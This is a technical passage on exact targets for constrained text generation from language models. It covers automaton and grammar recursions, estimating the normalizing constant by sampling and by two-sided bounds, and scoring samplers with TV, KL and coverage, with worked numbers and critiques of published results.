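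If the base model's probabilities depend only on depth and position, the task with 988 strings has 30 joint states that can still lead to a valid ending. Raising the maximum length to 100 increases the number of such states to 198.

Several types of bracket make the record much larger, because the order of the open brackets matters. The automaton would need a separate state for every possible stack of open brackets, and with two types and a depth of 30 there are more than a billion stacks. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, avoid this by working on one stack symbol at a time. To empty a stack in m tokens, the text must first remove the top symbol and then, in the tokens that remain, everything below it. If tokens are independent, then

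chance(top and rest in m) = Σ chance(top in u) · chance(rest in m − u)

where the sum runs over u, the number of tokens spent on the top symbol. For a single type of bracket, with opening and closing equally likely, an open bracket closes after one token with probability 1/2 and after three with probability 1/8. Two open brackets therefore both close after exactly four tokens with probability 1/2 · 1/8 + 1/8 · 1/2 = 1/8. The full recursion also sums over the parser's state at the point where the top symbol disappears.

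The table has an entry for each combination of stack symbol and number of tokens, rather than for each possible stack. The time to build it grows with the cube of the text's length. The method covers every language that a parser can read from left to right without guessing, which includes many data formats and programming languages. It gives exact values if the base model's tokens are independent or come from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each.

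### What the state has to record

Merging gives the right answer only if the state records everything that affects the future. Pachet's example with the integers 0 to 6, in which the text must end in 4 and 3 rarely follows 0, 1 in the target, shows how merging can fail. Its training data also contain 1,000 copies each of 6, 2, 5 and 6, 3, 4. An automaton that records only the last symbol merges the prefix 1, 2 with 6, 2, and 1, 3 with 6, 3. In the merged counts, 4 follows 2 in 10 of 1,010 cases and follows 3 in 1,001 of 1,011. A sampler using these values would still produce only valid strings, but Pachet calculates that it would choose 3 after 0, 1 with probability 0.991.

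The base model in this example is a variable-order Markov model, which predicts each symbol from the longest recent context that appears in the training data, up to a maximum length. Pachet's exact method uses these contexts as the base model's states and pairs them with the states of the constraint automaton. It keeps only contexts that occur in the training data, so the number of states stays far below the number of possible contexts.

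Pachet checked the method against brute force on two tasks small enough to list. In the integer example, both calculations gave a Z of 11/21. The second task generates four symbols and forbids two 2s in a row, which leaves 13 sequences with positive probability. The recursion and the full list both gave a Z of 0.684766214178, and their probabilities agreed to within rounding error. A batch of 20,000 samples had a TV of 0.009 from the exact distribution, about what chance alone would produce, and none broke the constraint. Anyone building a larger task can run the same check on a short version first.

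The larger test used the 592 notes of Bach's Prelude in C. The task was to write 32 notes that end on a C and never copy five notes in a row from the original. With contexts of up to six notes, 1,205 joint states were reachable, compared with 244 million possible six-note contexts. The backward pass took less than a tenth of a second.

The exact calculation also showed that the task becomes impossible with long contexts. Z was about 0.007 with one-note contexts, about 3 × 10⁻⁹ with two-note contexts, and zero with contexts of up to three notes or more. A model that follows such long contexts cannot avoid copying the original, so it cannot produce a valid string and there is no target to sample from. Pachet's main experiment therefore used a procedure that shortens the context whenever the longer one leads to a dead end. The output is valid, but it no longer follows the target of any single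 fixed base model.

### Where exact counting becomes hard

The backward recursion adds up paths through the automaton, so it gives the right Z only if each valid string has exactly one path through the constraint. A nondeterministic automaton can break this condition because it may have several moves for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state.

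*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) uses the constraint that the names Alice and Bob must occur two positions apart. With 0 for Alice, 1 for Bob and 2 for any other word, the string 0110 satisfies the constraint twice, through its first and third symbols and through its second and fourth. The 32 valid strings of length four have 36 accepting paths in total, so under a uniform base model a recursion over paths would give Z = 36/81 instead of the correct 32/81.

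The usual remedy is to convert the automaton into a deterministic one, but this can make it enormous. If the names must be 20 positions apart, the nondeterministic automaton needs 42 states. A deterministic one must track the last 20 symbols, which takes at least 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states. Sun and Meel note that exact counting for nondeterministic automata is #P-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist. Randomised algorithms can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage, with any chosen confidence, in polynomial time. Such an estimate may be good enough for generating text, but a test built on it has an inexact target.

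Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures with rules that can refer to themselves, run into the same difficulty because a grammar may derive one string in many ways. *Attention Meets Reachability* gives the example of a grammar in which a symbol S can become a, b or two copies of S. This grammar has 4,862 derivations for every string of ten symbols. Another grammar builds the same strings one letter at a time from left to right and has a single derivation for each. Derivations can be added up safely if the grammar is unambiguous, but some context-free languages have no unambiguous grammar.

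Nie and colleagues prove that computing the value function exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even if the base model draws every symbol independently. Their proof uses a uniform base model and strings of length n over k symbols. Multiplying the value of a first symbol by kⁿ⁻¹ gives the number of valid strings that start with it. Summing over all first symbols gives the total number of valid strings, which is known to be #P-complete to compute. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't conflict with Scribner and colleagues' method, which works for languages that a parser can read deterministically.

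### When the base model is a neural network

With a neural base model, the recursion can lose its computational advantage even under the simplest constraint. Two prefixes may lead to the same state of the constraint automaton, but the network will generally assign different probabilities to their continuations, as Özgü and colleagues point out. Every prefix then needs its own joint state. The equations still hold, but the recursion becomes the walk through a trie from the previous section.

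The bracket task with 988 strings has 30 joint states if the base model depends only on depth and position. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, it has 2,816, one for each prefix that can still lead to a valid string. That is manageable, but at a maximum length of 100, the first model would give 198 joint states and Qwen3-8B would give more than 10²⁰. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler example, the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". This probability can be read directly from a model with independent tokens, but computing it for a neural language model requires a sum over practically every possible text of that length.

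Parshakova and colleagues met this limit when they trained a recurrent neural network on samples from the motif task and then reweighted it with a learned reward. They knew the original task's entropy exactly, but could only approximate the reweighted network's distribution by sampling.

One way around the problem is to replace the network with a simpler model that approximates it. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) trains a hidden Markov model to do this and combines it with a deterministic constraint automaton. Sampling a text of n tokens takes time proportional to n · m · h², where m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states. Several hidden paths can produce the same text without causing errors, because the text's probability is the sum over those paths. The resulting values are exact for the hidden Markov model but approximate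 for the language model. Ayache and colleagues query recurrent networks with chosen strings to extract weighted automata, which are also approximations.

For a test with an exact target, it is safer to use the automaton itself as the base model. Ayache and colleagues describe 48 artificial machines from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata from samples. The machines have 4 to 23 symbols and 6 to 73 states, and they vary widely in difficulty. A third are deterministic, a third nondeterministic and a third hidden Markov models. With a deterministic constraint, the builder can compute Z exactly and draw exact samples from all 48 targets, but the simple entropy recursion works only for the deterministic machines. For the others, the builder can still compute the exact probability of any string and estimate the entropy by averaging −log target(y) over exact samples.

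## Word constraints on a pretrained language model

Suppose we want texts from GPT-2 that contain the word "Canada". There are far too many valid texts to list, and with a neural base model the backward recursion doesn't avoid listing them. But Z is the fraction of GPT-2's texts that contain "Canada", so we can estimate it by sampling texts and counting how many contain the word.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 toward nine targets of this kind and listed how often the base model produces each word. "US" appears in about 7 texts in 1,000, "Canada" in 2 in 1,000, "amazing" in 1 in 1,000 and "amusing" in 6 in 100,000. Z and the work needed to study a target therefore both vary more than a hundredfold between fairly ordinary words.

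### Counting accepted texts

For any given text, the base probability times the tilt can be computed exactly, and rejection sampling gives exact samples from the target. The normalizing constant Z and the KL divergences are estimates. An error in Z multiplies every target probability by the same factor.

At a frequency of 1 in 500, which is Khalifa and colleagues' figure for "Canada", collecting 1,000 exact samples takes about 500,000 draws. The same draws give an estimate of Z, whose relative standard error after N draws is

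√((1 − Z) / (N · Z))

or 3.2% in this case. That is an error of about 0.03 in log Z, which is small enough for most comparisons of samplers.

At a frequency of 1 in a million, 1,000 exact samples take a billion draws. With only 500,000 draws, there is a 61% chance of finding no valid text. In that case, we could still conclude with 95% confidence that Z is below 6 in a million, because the upper bound after zero successes in N draws is 3/N. Khalifa and colleagues needed roughly 48 hours to draw a million texts from the smallest GPT-2. At that speed, the "Canada" samples would take a day and the one-in-a-million samples about five and a half years. Newer hardware is faster, but the rarer word still takes 2,000 times as long as "Canada".

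For a graded tilt, rejection sampling also requires a known maximum, because the acceptance probability is the tilt divided by that maximum.

### From accepted texts to KL divergence

Accepted texts let us estimate the forward KL of any sampler whose probabilities we can read. If q(y) is the sampler's probability of producing text y, then under a word constraint

forward KL = average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over accepted texts − log Z

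A fine-tuned model gives q(y) in one pass over the text. For token-by-token guidance, we multiply the rescaled next-token probabilities to get q(y). Best-of-n, sequential Monte Carlo and most Markov chain methods can reach the same text in too many ways for us to sum their probabilities, so this formula can't score them directly.

The base model is a useful baseline. When q equals p, every log-ratio is zero, so the forward KL is −log Z, which is 6.2 for "Canada" and 13.8 for the one-in-a-million word. A sampler with a higher forward KL than this has moved away from the target. If a fine-tuned model's log-ratio averages −5.7 over the "Canada" texts, its forward KL is 6.2 − 5.7 = 0.5. The difference between two samplers' forward KLs does not depend on Z.

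Reverse KL needs texts from the sampler instead:

reverse KL = average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the sampler's texts + log Z

This is finite only if the sampler never omits the word. The average is the KL divergence of the sampler from the base model, and estimates of it can be noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) compares estimators on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews. It finds that a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with an exact average over all possible next tokens, has the lowest spread. This method does not work for forward KL because it would require the target's next-token probabilities.

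### Bounding log Z from both sides

If the word is too rare for counting, we can use importance sampling with a proposal q that produces it more often. The weights are:

w(y) = p(y) · tilt(y) / q(y)

The average of K such weights is an unbiased estimate of Z if q gives every valid text some probability. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, point out that extra samples cannot make up for a valid text that the proposal never produces. A proposal that gives some valid texts a tiny probability is almost as bad in practice. If its samples miss texts that hold half of the target's probability, the estimates can agree closely but be only about half the true Z.

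Zhao and colleagues deal with this by bounding log Z from below and above. The average weight has expectation Z, so by Jensen's inequality its expected logarithm is at most log Z, which gives the lower bound. With a single draw, this bound falls short of log Z by exactly the reverse KL between the proposal and the target.

For the upper bound, we replace one of the K draws, chosen at random, with an exact sample from the target. Let A be the average weight of the K texts. The probability of a particular set of texts under this procedure is A/Z times its probability under K ordinary draws. Sets with a high average weight therefore come up more often, which makes the expected value of log A at least log Z. For a single draw, it exceeds log Z by the forward KL of the proposal.

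The three-bit example from the introduction, in which each 1 doubles the tilt, shows the bounds at work. Z is 27/8, so log Z is 1.216. With the uniform base model as the proposal, the bounds are:

| Texts per estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.040 | 1.386 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 1.124 | 1.306 | 0.182 |

The gap in the first row is the sum of the uniform distribution's two KL divergences from the target, 0.177 and 0.170.

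The same argument works for sequential Monte Carlo, which estimates Z by multiplying the average weights from successive steps. For the upper bound, resampling must always keep one partial text that is the beginning of the exact sample. Zhao and colleagues introduced this version.

With K texts, the gap also bounds how far the target is from the sampler that draws them and returns one, chosen in proportion to its weight. We can't compute this sampler's probabilities directly, but its KL divergence from the target in each direction is no larger than the corresponding part of the gap. A small gap therefore shows that the sampler is close to the target in both directions. The gap can be large even when the sampler is close, because it also counts differences in the texts that the sampler discards.

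For the one-in-a-million word, a single exact sample takes about a million draws rather than a billion, or two days at Khalifa and colleagues' speed. But the bounds hold on average over many runs, and *Open CDLM* (2026) warns that estimates from individual runs can fall on the wrong side of the true value. A single exact sample may also come from a part of the target that the proposal already covers well, so it is better to use several.

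### The experiments of 2024

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on short texts and small models, using classifier scores instead of word constraints. In one experiment, a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters continued "Once upon a time, there was a" for 10 tokens. A story was valid if a classifier rated it more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding valid stories by rejection could take hundreds of thousands of draws. The researchers computed the bounds 20 times for each setting, with different exact samples.

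With the base model as the proposal, plain importance sampling generally found no valid story, which would make the lower bound minus infinity. The researchers had added 10⁻¹⁶ to every tilt to avoid this, so the bound was about −36. Resampling with a learned value function eventually brought the two bounds together. Using the value function to choose each token brought them together with far fewer texts, and adding resampling to that made little difference.

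Three further tasks were used to compare six ways of training a sampler. The toxicity task used 20 tokens and set the tilt to the classifier's probability. In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium had to continue "I bought this" for 10 tokens as a one-star review. In the infilling task, the TinyStories model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given 10-token ending. Exact samples for infilling take very little computation, because the first 15 tokens of any 25-token text sampled from the base model are an exact sample for the last 10.

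Four of the methods learn a value function for token-by-token guidance. The contrastive method raises the value of prefixes from target texts and lowers that of prefixes its current values favour too much. Soft Q-learning makes each value agree with the values one token later. SIXO trains a classifier to tell target prefixes from base-model prefixes, and FUDGE trains one to predict the final tilt. The other two methods train the sampler directly: distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises forward KL, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) minimises reverse KL. The results, with reverse KL before forward KL, were:

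| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On the toxicity task, PPO had the lowest reverse KL but a higher forward KL than DPG and the contrastive method, as expected from its training objective. DPG did best on infilling, where it could train on exact samples.

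For the toxicity and sentiment tasks, the researchers estimated log Z from bounds with 500 texts each and used one common value for all methods. They averaged the log-ratios over 2,000 texts from each sampler and 2,000 exact samples, which took several hours to collect for the toxicity task. They judged these averages unlikely to be off by more than 0.10. An error in log Z would shift every reverse KL one way and every forward KL the other way by the same amount, so it could not change the ranking within either direction and would cancel when the two are added. On toxicity, the sums are 2.18 for the contrastive method, 2.21 for DPG and 2.30 for PPO, which are much closer together than the KLs in either direction alone.

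Zhao and colleagues also raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power, and wrote that they could then no longer draw exact samples or compute the upper bound that depends on them. But this tilt never exceeds 1, so rejection sampling would still give exact samples, though more slowly.

### Later uses

Much of the later work uses only the lower bound, which needs no exact samples. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) scores each sampler by the logarithm of its average weight. The expected score is at most log Z minus the sampler's reverse KL. Since log Z is the same for every sampler on a given task, a higher score is better, even though nobody knows the best possible score. The score can still be misleading if a sampler misses part of the target and its runs happen to agree.

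*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo to estimate the normalising constant of a language model's probabilities raised to a power, and derives a measure of the model's uncertainty from it. Its proposal leaves out unlikely tokens, so the estimate is too low even on average. A word-constraint test that used such a proposal would have the same bias.

*Open CDLM* applies the two-sided identity to diffusion language models, which build a text from random noise. The unknown sum runs over all the hidden noise that could have led to a given text. The noise the model started from serves as the exact sample, so only texts the model generated come with one. The paper cautions that a gap measured on these texts need not hold for others.

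### Spelling, word boundaries and length

The constraint "contains the word Canada" needs a more precise definition because the model can build the same word from different tokens. A checker that looks for a single "Canada" token would miss some valid texts. It is safer to convert the tokens to text and search that, while keeping the original token sequence for scoring.

A word can also appear inside another. "Paris" is in "Parisian" and, if the search ignores capitals, in "comparison". Requiring a space or punctuation mark on each side removes these cases, but the builder then has to decide how to treat a text that reaches its length limit right after "Paris". The same rule has to apply to the base model's frequency, the exact samples and every sampler under test.

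Longer texts have more chances to contain the word. If the word were equally likely at every position, one that appears in 1 in 500 texts of 25 tokens would appear in about 1 in 313 texts of 40 tokens, which raises log Z by 0.47. The builder can fix the number of tokens, as Zhao and colleagues do, or include the end-of-text symbol and let the length vary. In Xefteri and colleagues' task, the generated sentence must match a given syntax tree, which fixes the number of words.

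Common sampling settings also alter the base model. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws only from the most likely next tokens. Khalifa and colleagues used it to measure diversity but switched to unmodified sampling for KL. They report that "amazing" appears in 1 in 1,000 texts, but in a separate run they found it in 4,600 of a million, probably because the text lengths or sampling settings differed. Using the wrong rate would put every forward KL off by about 1.5, which is more than most samplers' distance from the target in the toxicity task.

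### Changing the task to make Z exact

We can know Z exactly with a real base model if we give up the word constraint. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model with two prompts. The base model is the language model given the first prompt, and the target is the same model given the second. The tilt is the target probability divided by the base probability, so Z is 1. The value of a prefix is the same ratio for the prefix, and sampling with the second prompt gives exact samples from the target. However, the tilt does not correspond to a requirement that a user would write down.

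The other option is to keep the word constraint and replace the base model with a hidden Markov model trained to imitate it. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), such a model with h hidden states and a vocabulary of V tokens has h² transition probabilities, hV token probabilities and h starting probabilities. For 1,000 states and 50,000 tokens, that is about 51 million numbers. If the required word is a single token, the constraint only needs to record whether it has appeared, so there are 2,000 joint states at each position. Each additional required word doubles that number.

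*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) uses dynamic programming to compute the hidden Markov model's probability that the required words will still appear, then multiplies the pretrained model's next-token probabilities by that probability. Every output then contains the words. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* extends the approach from keywords to the automaton constraints of the previous section.

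The resulting output distribution combines the real model's token probabilities with the hidden Markov model's predictions about the rest of the text, and it matches neither model's target. Those predictions can be poor because the hidden Markov model condenses the text so far into one probability for each hidden state. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) adds a neural network that takes the prefix as input, and measures the fit by comparing the probabilities that the imitation and GPT-2 Large give to the same continuations.

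If the hidden Markov model is the base model of the test, then Z, the value function and the samples are all exact, but they belong to a different target. Z is the frequency of "Canada" in the hidden Markov model's texts. Even if this equals GPT-2's frequency, the word may appear in different contexts. Scoring a sampler built on GPT-2 against this target would therefore mix the sampler's errors with the hidden Markov model's errors in imitating GPT-2. To avoid this, the sampler has to take its next-token probabilities from the hidden Markov model as well.

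## Scoring a sampler against the exact target

When the target is known exactly, scoring a sampler also requires its output distribution, which we can often compute exactly on a small task. The distance between the two distributions then has no sampling noise. It is worth checking whether this is possible before drawing any texts, because noise in an estimated distance can look like a fault in the sampler.

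### Computing the output law

Fine-tuned models, local masking and token-by-token guidance give the probability of any text directly, so we compute it for every text on the list. On a small task, we can also calculate the output probabilities of best-of-n with a formula. If F(r) is the base model's probability of a reward of at most r, and G(r) its probability of a reward below r, the best of n draws has reward r with probability F(r)ⁿ − G(r)ⁿ. Texts with equal rewards share that probability in proportion to their base probabilities. For a Markov chain on K texts, we get the output distribution after any number of steps by multiplying the starting distribution by the K × K table of transition probabilities once per step.

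Sequential Monte Carlo usually needs draws, because each output depends on a whole population of partial texts. Rohatgi and colleagues also used draws for their backtracking chain on the task with the forbidden letter c. But even at their longest length, 10, the tree has only 88,573 prefixes and complete strings, so a computer can solve for the chain's output distribution exactly.

We can sometimes compute the distance without listing every string. Nie and colleagues did so for the 614 million 30-bit strings with at most fifteen 1s. Local masking draws bits from the base model until it has written fifteen 1s, then writes only 0s. The ratio of target to sampler probability therefore depends only on the position of the fifteenth 1, if there is one. The strings fall into 17 groups, and summing over the groups gives a TV distance of 0.909.

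### TV and the two KL divergences

Write q(y) for the sampler's probability of producing text y. The three distances are

TV = ½ Σ |target(y) − q(y)|

forward KL = Σ target(y) · log(target(y)/q(y))

reverse KL = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/target(y))

The sums run over every text that either distribution can produce, including invalid ones. Summing the TV over only the valid texts is an easy mistake, and for the base model in the 17-string task it gives 0.234 instead of the correct 0.469. The equivalent formula Σ max(0, target(y) − q(y)) avoids this mistake because invalid texts add nothing to it.

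Here are three samplers for the 17-string task. The last one starts with 0 at the correct rate, but after a first 1 it writes a second 1 four times in five instead of half the time.

| Sampler | Valid outputs | TV | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53% | 0.469 | 0.632 | infinite |
| Never returns 00000, otherwise correct | 100% | 0.059 | infinite | 0.061 |
| Writes too many 1s in second place | 100% | 0.282 | 0.210 | 0.181 |

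TV is always finite, so it can rank all three, but losing rare texts barely changes it. A single omission makes forward KL infinite, and a single invalid output does the same to reverse KL, as in the introduction's examples. Omissions raise reverse KL only slightly. A sampler that misses half of the target's probability but is otherwise correct has a reverse KL of log 2, or about 0.69.

### Reverse KL as lost reward

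For an exponential tilt, reverse KL has a direct meaning in units of reward. The introduction showed that a sampler's average reward minus β · KL(q‖p) equals β log Z − β · KL(q‖target). The target itself earns β log Z, so the sampler's shortfall is

loss in KL-regularised reward = β · reverse KL

where "KL-regularised" means that the total includes the penalty for moving away from the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues call this loss the regret. In their task with uniform bits, the reward is the fraction of 1s and β is 1/H, where H is the length. The results are the same at every length:

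| Sampler | Average reward | Penalty | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Always returns all 1s | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

The sampler that always returns 1s has the highest average reward but also the largest loss. Dividing the loss by β gives the reverse KL, which at length 100 is 31 for this sampler and 12 for the unmodified base model.

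A small loss does not guarantee a small divergence. For example, when β is 0.01, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a reverse KL of 1. The identity relating the loss to the reverse KL does not apply to a hard constraint, which has no β.

### Coverage

Forward KL is infinite whether the sampler omits one rare text or most of the target. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that separates these cases. They define coverage at a threshold M as

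coverage(M) = probability that target(y)/q(y) ≥ M, for y drawn from the target

Lower coverage is better, despite the name. The sampler that never returns 00000 has a coverage of 1/17 at every threshold from 1 upward, and one that omitted nine of the 17 strings would have at least 9/17. Under a hard constraint, the base model has the same ratio, 1/Z, for every valid text, so its coverage is 1 up to a threshold of 1/Z and 0 above it.

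The sampler produces a text with a ratio of 1,000 a thousand times less often than the target does, so finding it takes a thousand times as many draws. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-n succeeds only if coverage is good at a threshold of about n.

Forward KL is the average of log(target/q) over texts from the target, and coverage describes the upper tail of the same quantity. For thresholds above e, Chen and colleagues give the bound

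coverage(M) ≤ forward KL / (log M − 1)

With a forward KL of 1, at most 17% of the target's probability can lie on texts that the sampler produces a thousand times too rarely. The true share can be far below this bound. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph reasoning task, forward KL fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of best-of-n results when n was large. Forward KL also grew in proportion to the length of the text, but coverage did not.

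### Success rate and the distribution of valid texts

Under a hard constraint, forward KL combines two failures that need different remedies. Let s be the success rate, the probability that the sampler's output is valid. For every valid text, q(y) is s times the probability of y among the sampler's valid outputs. Dividing the target by q(y), taking logarithms and averaging over the target gives

forward KL = −log s + KL(target ‖ sampler given success)

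*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same split from a Pythagorean theorem for KL divergence. Discarding invalid outputs removes the first term but leaves the second unchanged, and it requires 1/s draws per valid text.

For the base model, the second term is zero, so its forward KL comes entirely from invalid texts. The sampler that writes too many 1s in second place produces only valid texts, but its forward KL is 0.210, the same as that of a sampler that writes invalid texts 19% of the time and otherwise matches the target exactly. A count of valid outputs would rank the sampler with too many 1s far above the other.

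*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps reverse KL finite by scoring a filtered version of each sampler, which redraws until the output is valid. The filter turns the base model into a rejection sampler, which would get a perfect score of zero on any task, so the filtered score is informative only alongside the success rate.

### The error floor

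If we can't compute the output law, we can draw N texts and use their frequencies in place of q(y). Even a perfect sampler then has a TV above zero. The count of a text with target probability t has a standard deviation of √(N · t(1 − t)), and the average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Dividing by N, summing over the texts and halving gives

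expected TV of a perfect sampler ≈ Σ √(t(1 − t) / (2πN))

For K equally likely texts and N draws, the floor is about √(K/(2πN)). With 988 texts and 10,000 draws it is 0.125, which is larger than many of the differences a test is meant to measure. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1.6 million draws. *TURF* (2022) proves that, for any distribution over K outcomes, the expected error is at most a constant times √(K/N).

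The approximation requires several draws per text. For 10,000 draws from the motif task's 1,113,640 equally likely strings, it would give an impossible TV of 4.2. The correct figure is 0.99, because the draws would miss 99% of the strings.

The floor is lower when a few texts hold most of the probability, because their frequencies quickly become accurate and the remaining texts can add little error. On their task with 988 bracket strings and a small artificial base model, Nie and colleagues measured a TV of 0.014 for an exact sampler with 10,000 draws. A uniform target with the same floor would have only about a dozen texts. It is therefore better to calculate the floor from the actual target than from the number of texts.

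Pachet's checks of an exact sampler agree with the formula. With 20,000 draws, the TV was 0.0017 on the task with two valid sequences, where the formula gives 0.0016. On the task with 13 valid sequences, the TV was 0.0092, and the formula gives about 0.010 for 13 equally likely sequences. In both cases, the TV computed directly from the sampler's output distribution was zero to within rounding error.

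Reverse KL estimated from counts also has a floor, of about (K − 1)/(2N). In Rohatgi and colleagues' task, the target has 2^H strings of length H, and they drew 10 · 2^H strings from each sampler, so a perfect sampler would have scored about 0.05 at every length. The floor therefore cannot explain why the gap between their two samplers widened as the strings grew longer.

### A TV of 0.601 for an exact sampler

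The floor can also show that a published explanation is wrong. For their task with 24 JSON records, Nie and colleagues' main text gives a TV of 0.601 for a sampler with exact values, and attributes it to sampling variance. Their appendix contains several other measurements for the same 24 records. In this table, the last column gives the highest floor that any target with 24 texts could have:

| Where and how measured | Base model | Local masking | Exact values | Highest floor |
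|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, 10,000 draws | Small artificial model | 0.847 | 0.601 | 0.019 |
| Appendix, 5,000 draws | Small artificial model | 0.843 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Appendix, computed without draws | Qwen3-8B | 0.681 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |
| Appendix, 10,000 draws | Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.014 | 0.019 |

Sampling variance cannot produce a TV of 0.601 with thousands of draws. A perfect sampler for 24 equally likely texts would typically score that badly only with about a dozen draws. A sampler with exact values does not draw invalid texts, so the low average probability of a valid completion (0.066), which the main text cites, does not explain the score either. Even if only 6.6% of 5,000 draws had been valid, a perfect sampler would have scored about 0.1.

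The 0.601 is therefore more likely a mistake in the code or the table, and the appendix's 0.006 is more believable. The task with 18 records has the same problem. The main text gives 0.097 and the appendix gives 0.017, while the floor with 5,000 draws is at most 0.023.

The last two rows also give different results for local masking. The draws in the last row came from a fast implementation in which a small model proposes tokens and Qwen3-8B accepts or rejects them. If both rows had the same target, the frequencies of the drawn texts must differ from the computed output law by a TV of at least 0.105, more than five times the floor. Something besides chance must therefore have differed between the two runs. With exact values, the same implementation had a TV of 0.031 on the task with four records, where the floor is at most 0.007, so that sampler was close to the target but probably not exact.

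### Estimates that mislead

Forward KL is especially hard to estimate from counts because it is infinite if the sample misses even one text from the target. If the target has 988 equally likely texts, 5,000 draws from a perfect sampler would miss about six. Chen and colleagues give the simpler example of a coin that rarely lands heads. Any finite series of tosses might contain no heads, so the expected forward KL of the observed frequencies is infinite. Adding a small count to every text makes the estimate finite, but the result then depends on the amount added.

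It is better to use the sampler's own probabilities when they are available. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator from *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* then works for forward KL too, because the value function of an exact task gives the target's next-token probabilities. We can draw texts from the target, compute the exact KL between the target's and the sampler's next-token distributions at each prefix, and sum these values over each text. The average of the sums is an unbiased estimate of the forward KL.

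This works because the logarithm turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum, but TV has no such rule. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with the forbidden letter c in which the value function is slightly too high after every a. With an error of 10%, the sampler writes a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, a TV of 0.024 at each step. Over 100 letters these add up to 2.4, but the TV between complete strings is only about 0.19. The sum of the average per-step distances is an upper bound on the TV between complete texts, but it can be too loose to be useful. An average over steps can be far below that TV. Nie and colleagues report average per-step shifts of 0.069 and 0.150 for two correction methods, and warn that these are not estimates of the TV between complete texts.

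A reference built from the samplers' own outputs is another source of error. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, tested samplers on grammars with infinitely many valid texts. They could not compute the target, so they measured the KL divergence from the base model on all the texts they had observed. The base model's probabilities on valid texts are proportional to the target's, so this measure differs from the reverse KL by an unknown constant.

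The constant cancels in the difference between two samplers' scores, but not in their ratio. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that their best method reduced KL by a factor of 5.07 compared with local masking on one set of tasks, but the true reverse KL may have fallen by a different factor.

Their estimates used 100 runs per method, which is another problem if few outputs repeat. If all 100 texts differ, each has a frequency of 1/100, and the score depends only on the base model's average log-probability for those texts. A sampler that draws from a narrow set of likely texts could then score better than one that follows the target. A pooled reference also omits any text that no sampler finds. In the 17-string task, two samplers that never return 00000 would both get a perfect score if we rescaled the target to the 16 strings they found.

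### Controls

An exact sampler should run through the same code as the samplers under test, with the same number of draws. Its score estimates the floor. If that score is far above the calculated floor, there is probably a mistake in the target, the sampler or the counting.

The unmodified base model provides a baseline for judging a sampler's scores. Under a hard constraint, its forward KL is −log Z and its TV is 1 − Z. A sampler with a TV of 0.2 is a large improvement if Z is 0.001, since the base model's TV is then 0.999, but it is worse than the base model if Z is 0.9, since the base model's TV is then 0.1.

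Several random seeds are necessary because a single run can be unrepresentative even when the distance is exact. Nie and colleagues' main result for local masking on the 988 bracket strings is a TV of 0.418. When they repeated the experiment with ten randomly generated base models, the average was 0.319, with a standard deviation of 0.103. The exact sampler averaged 0.009, and its worst result, 0.020, was far better than local masking's best, 0.133. When they estimated the value function from sampled completions in another test, 8 completions per estimate gave a TV of 0.018 and 64 gave 0.036, although more completions should make the estimates more accurate. Each figure came from a single run, so we can't conclude from them that extra completions do harm.

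The test should also vary the length and the strength of the tilt, because a sampler that does well at one setting can fail at another. The base model needs a new score at each setting. In the task with uniform bits, doubling the reward for each 1 while keeping β fixed raises the base model's reverse KL from 0.12 to 0.43 per bit.

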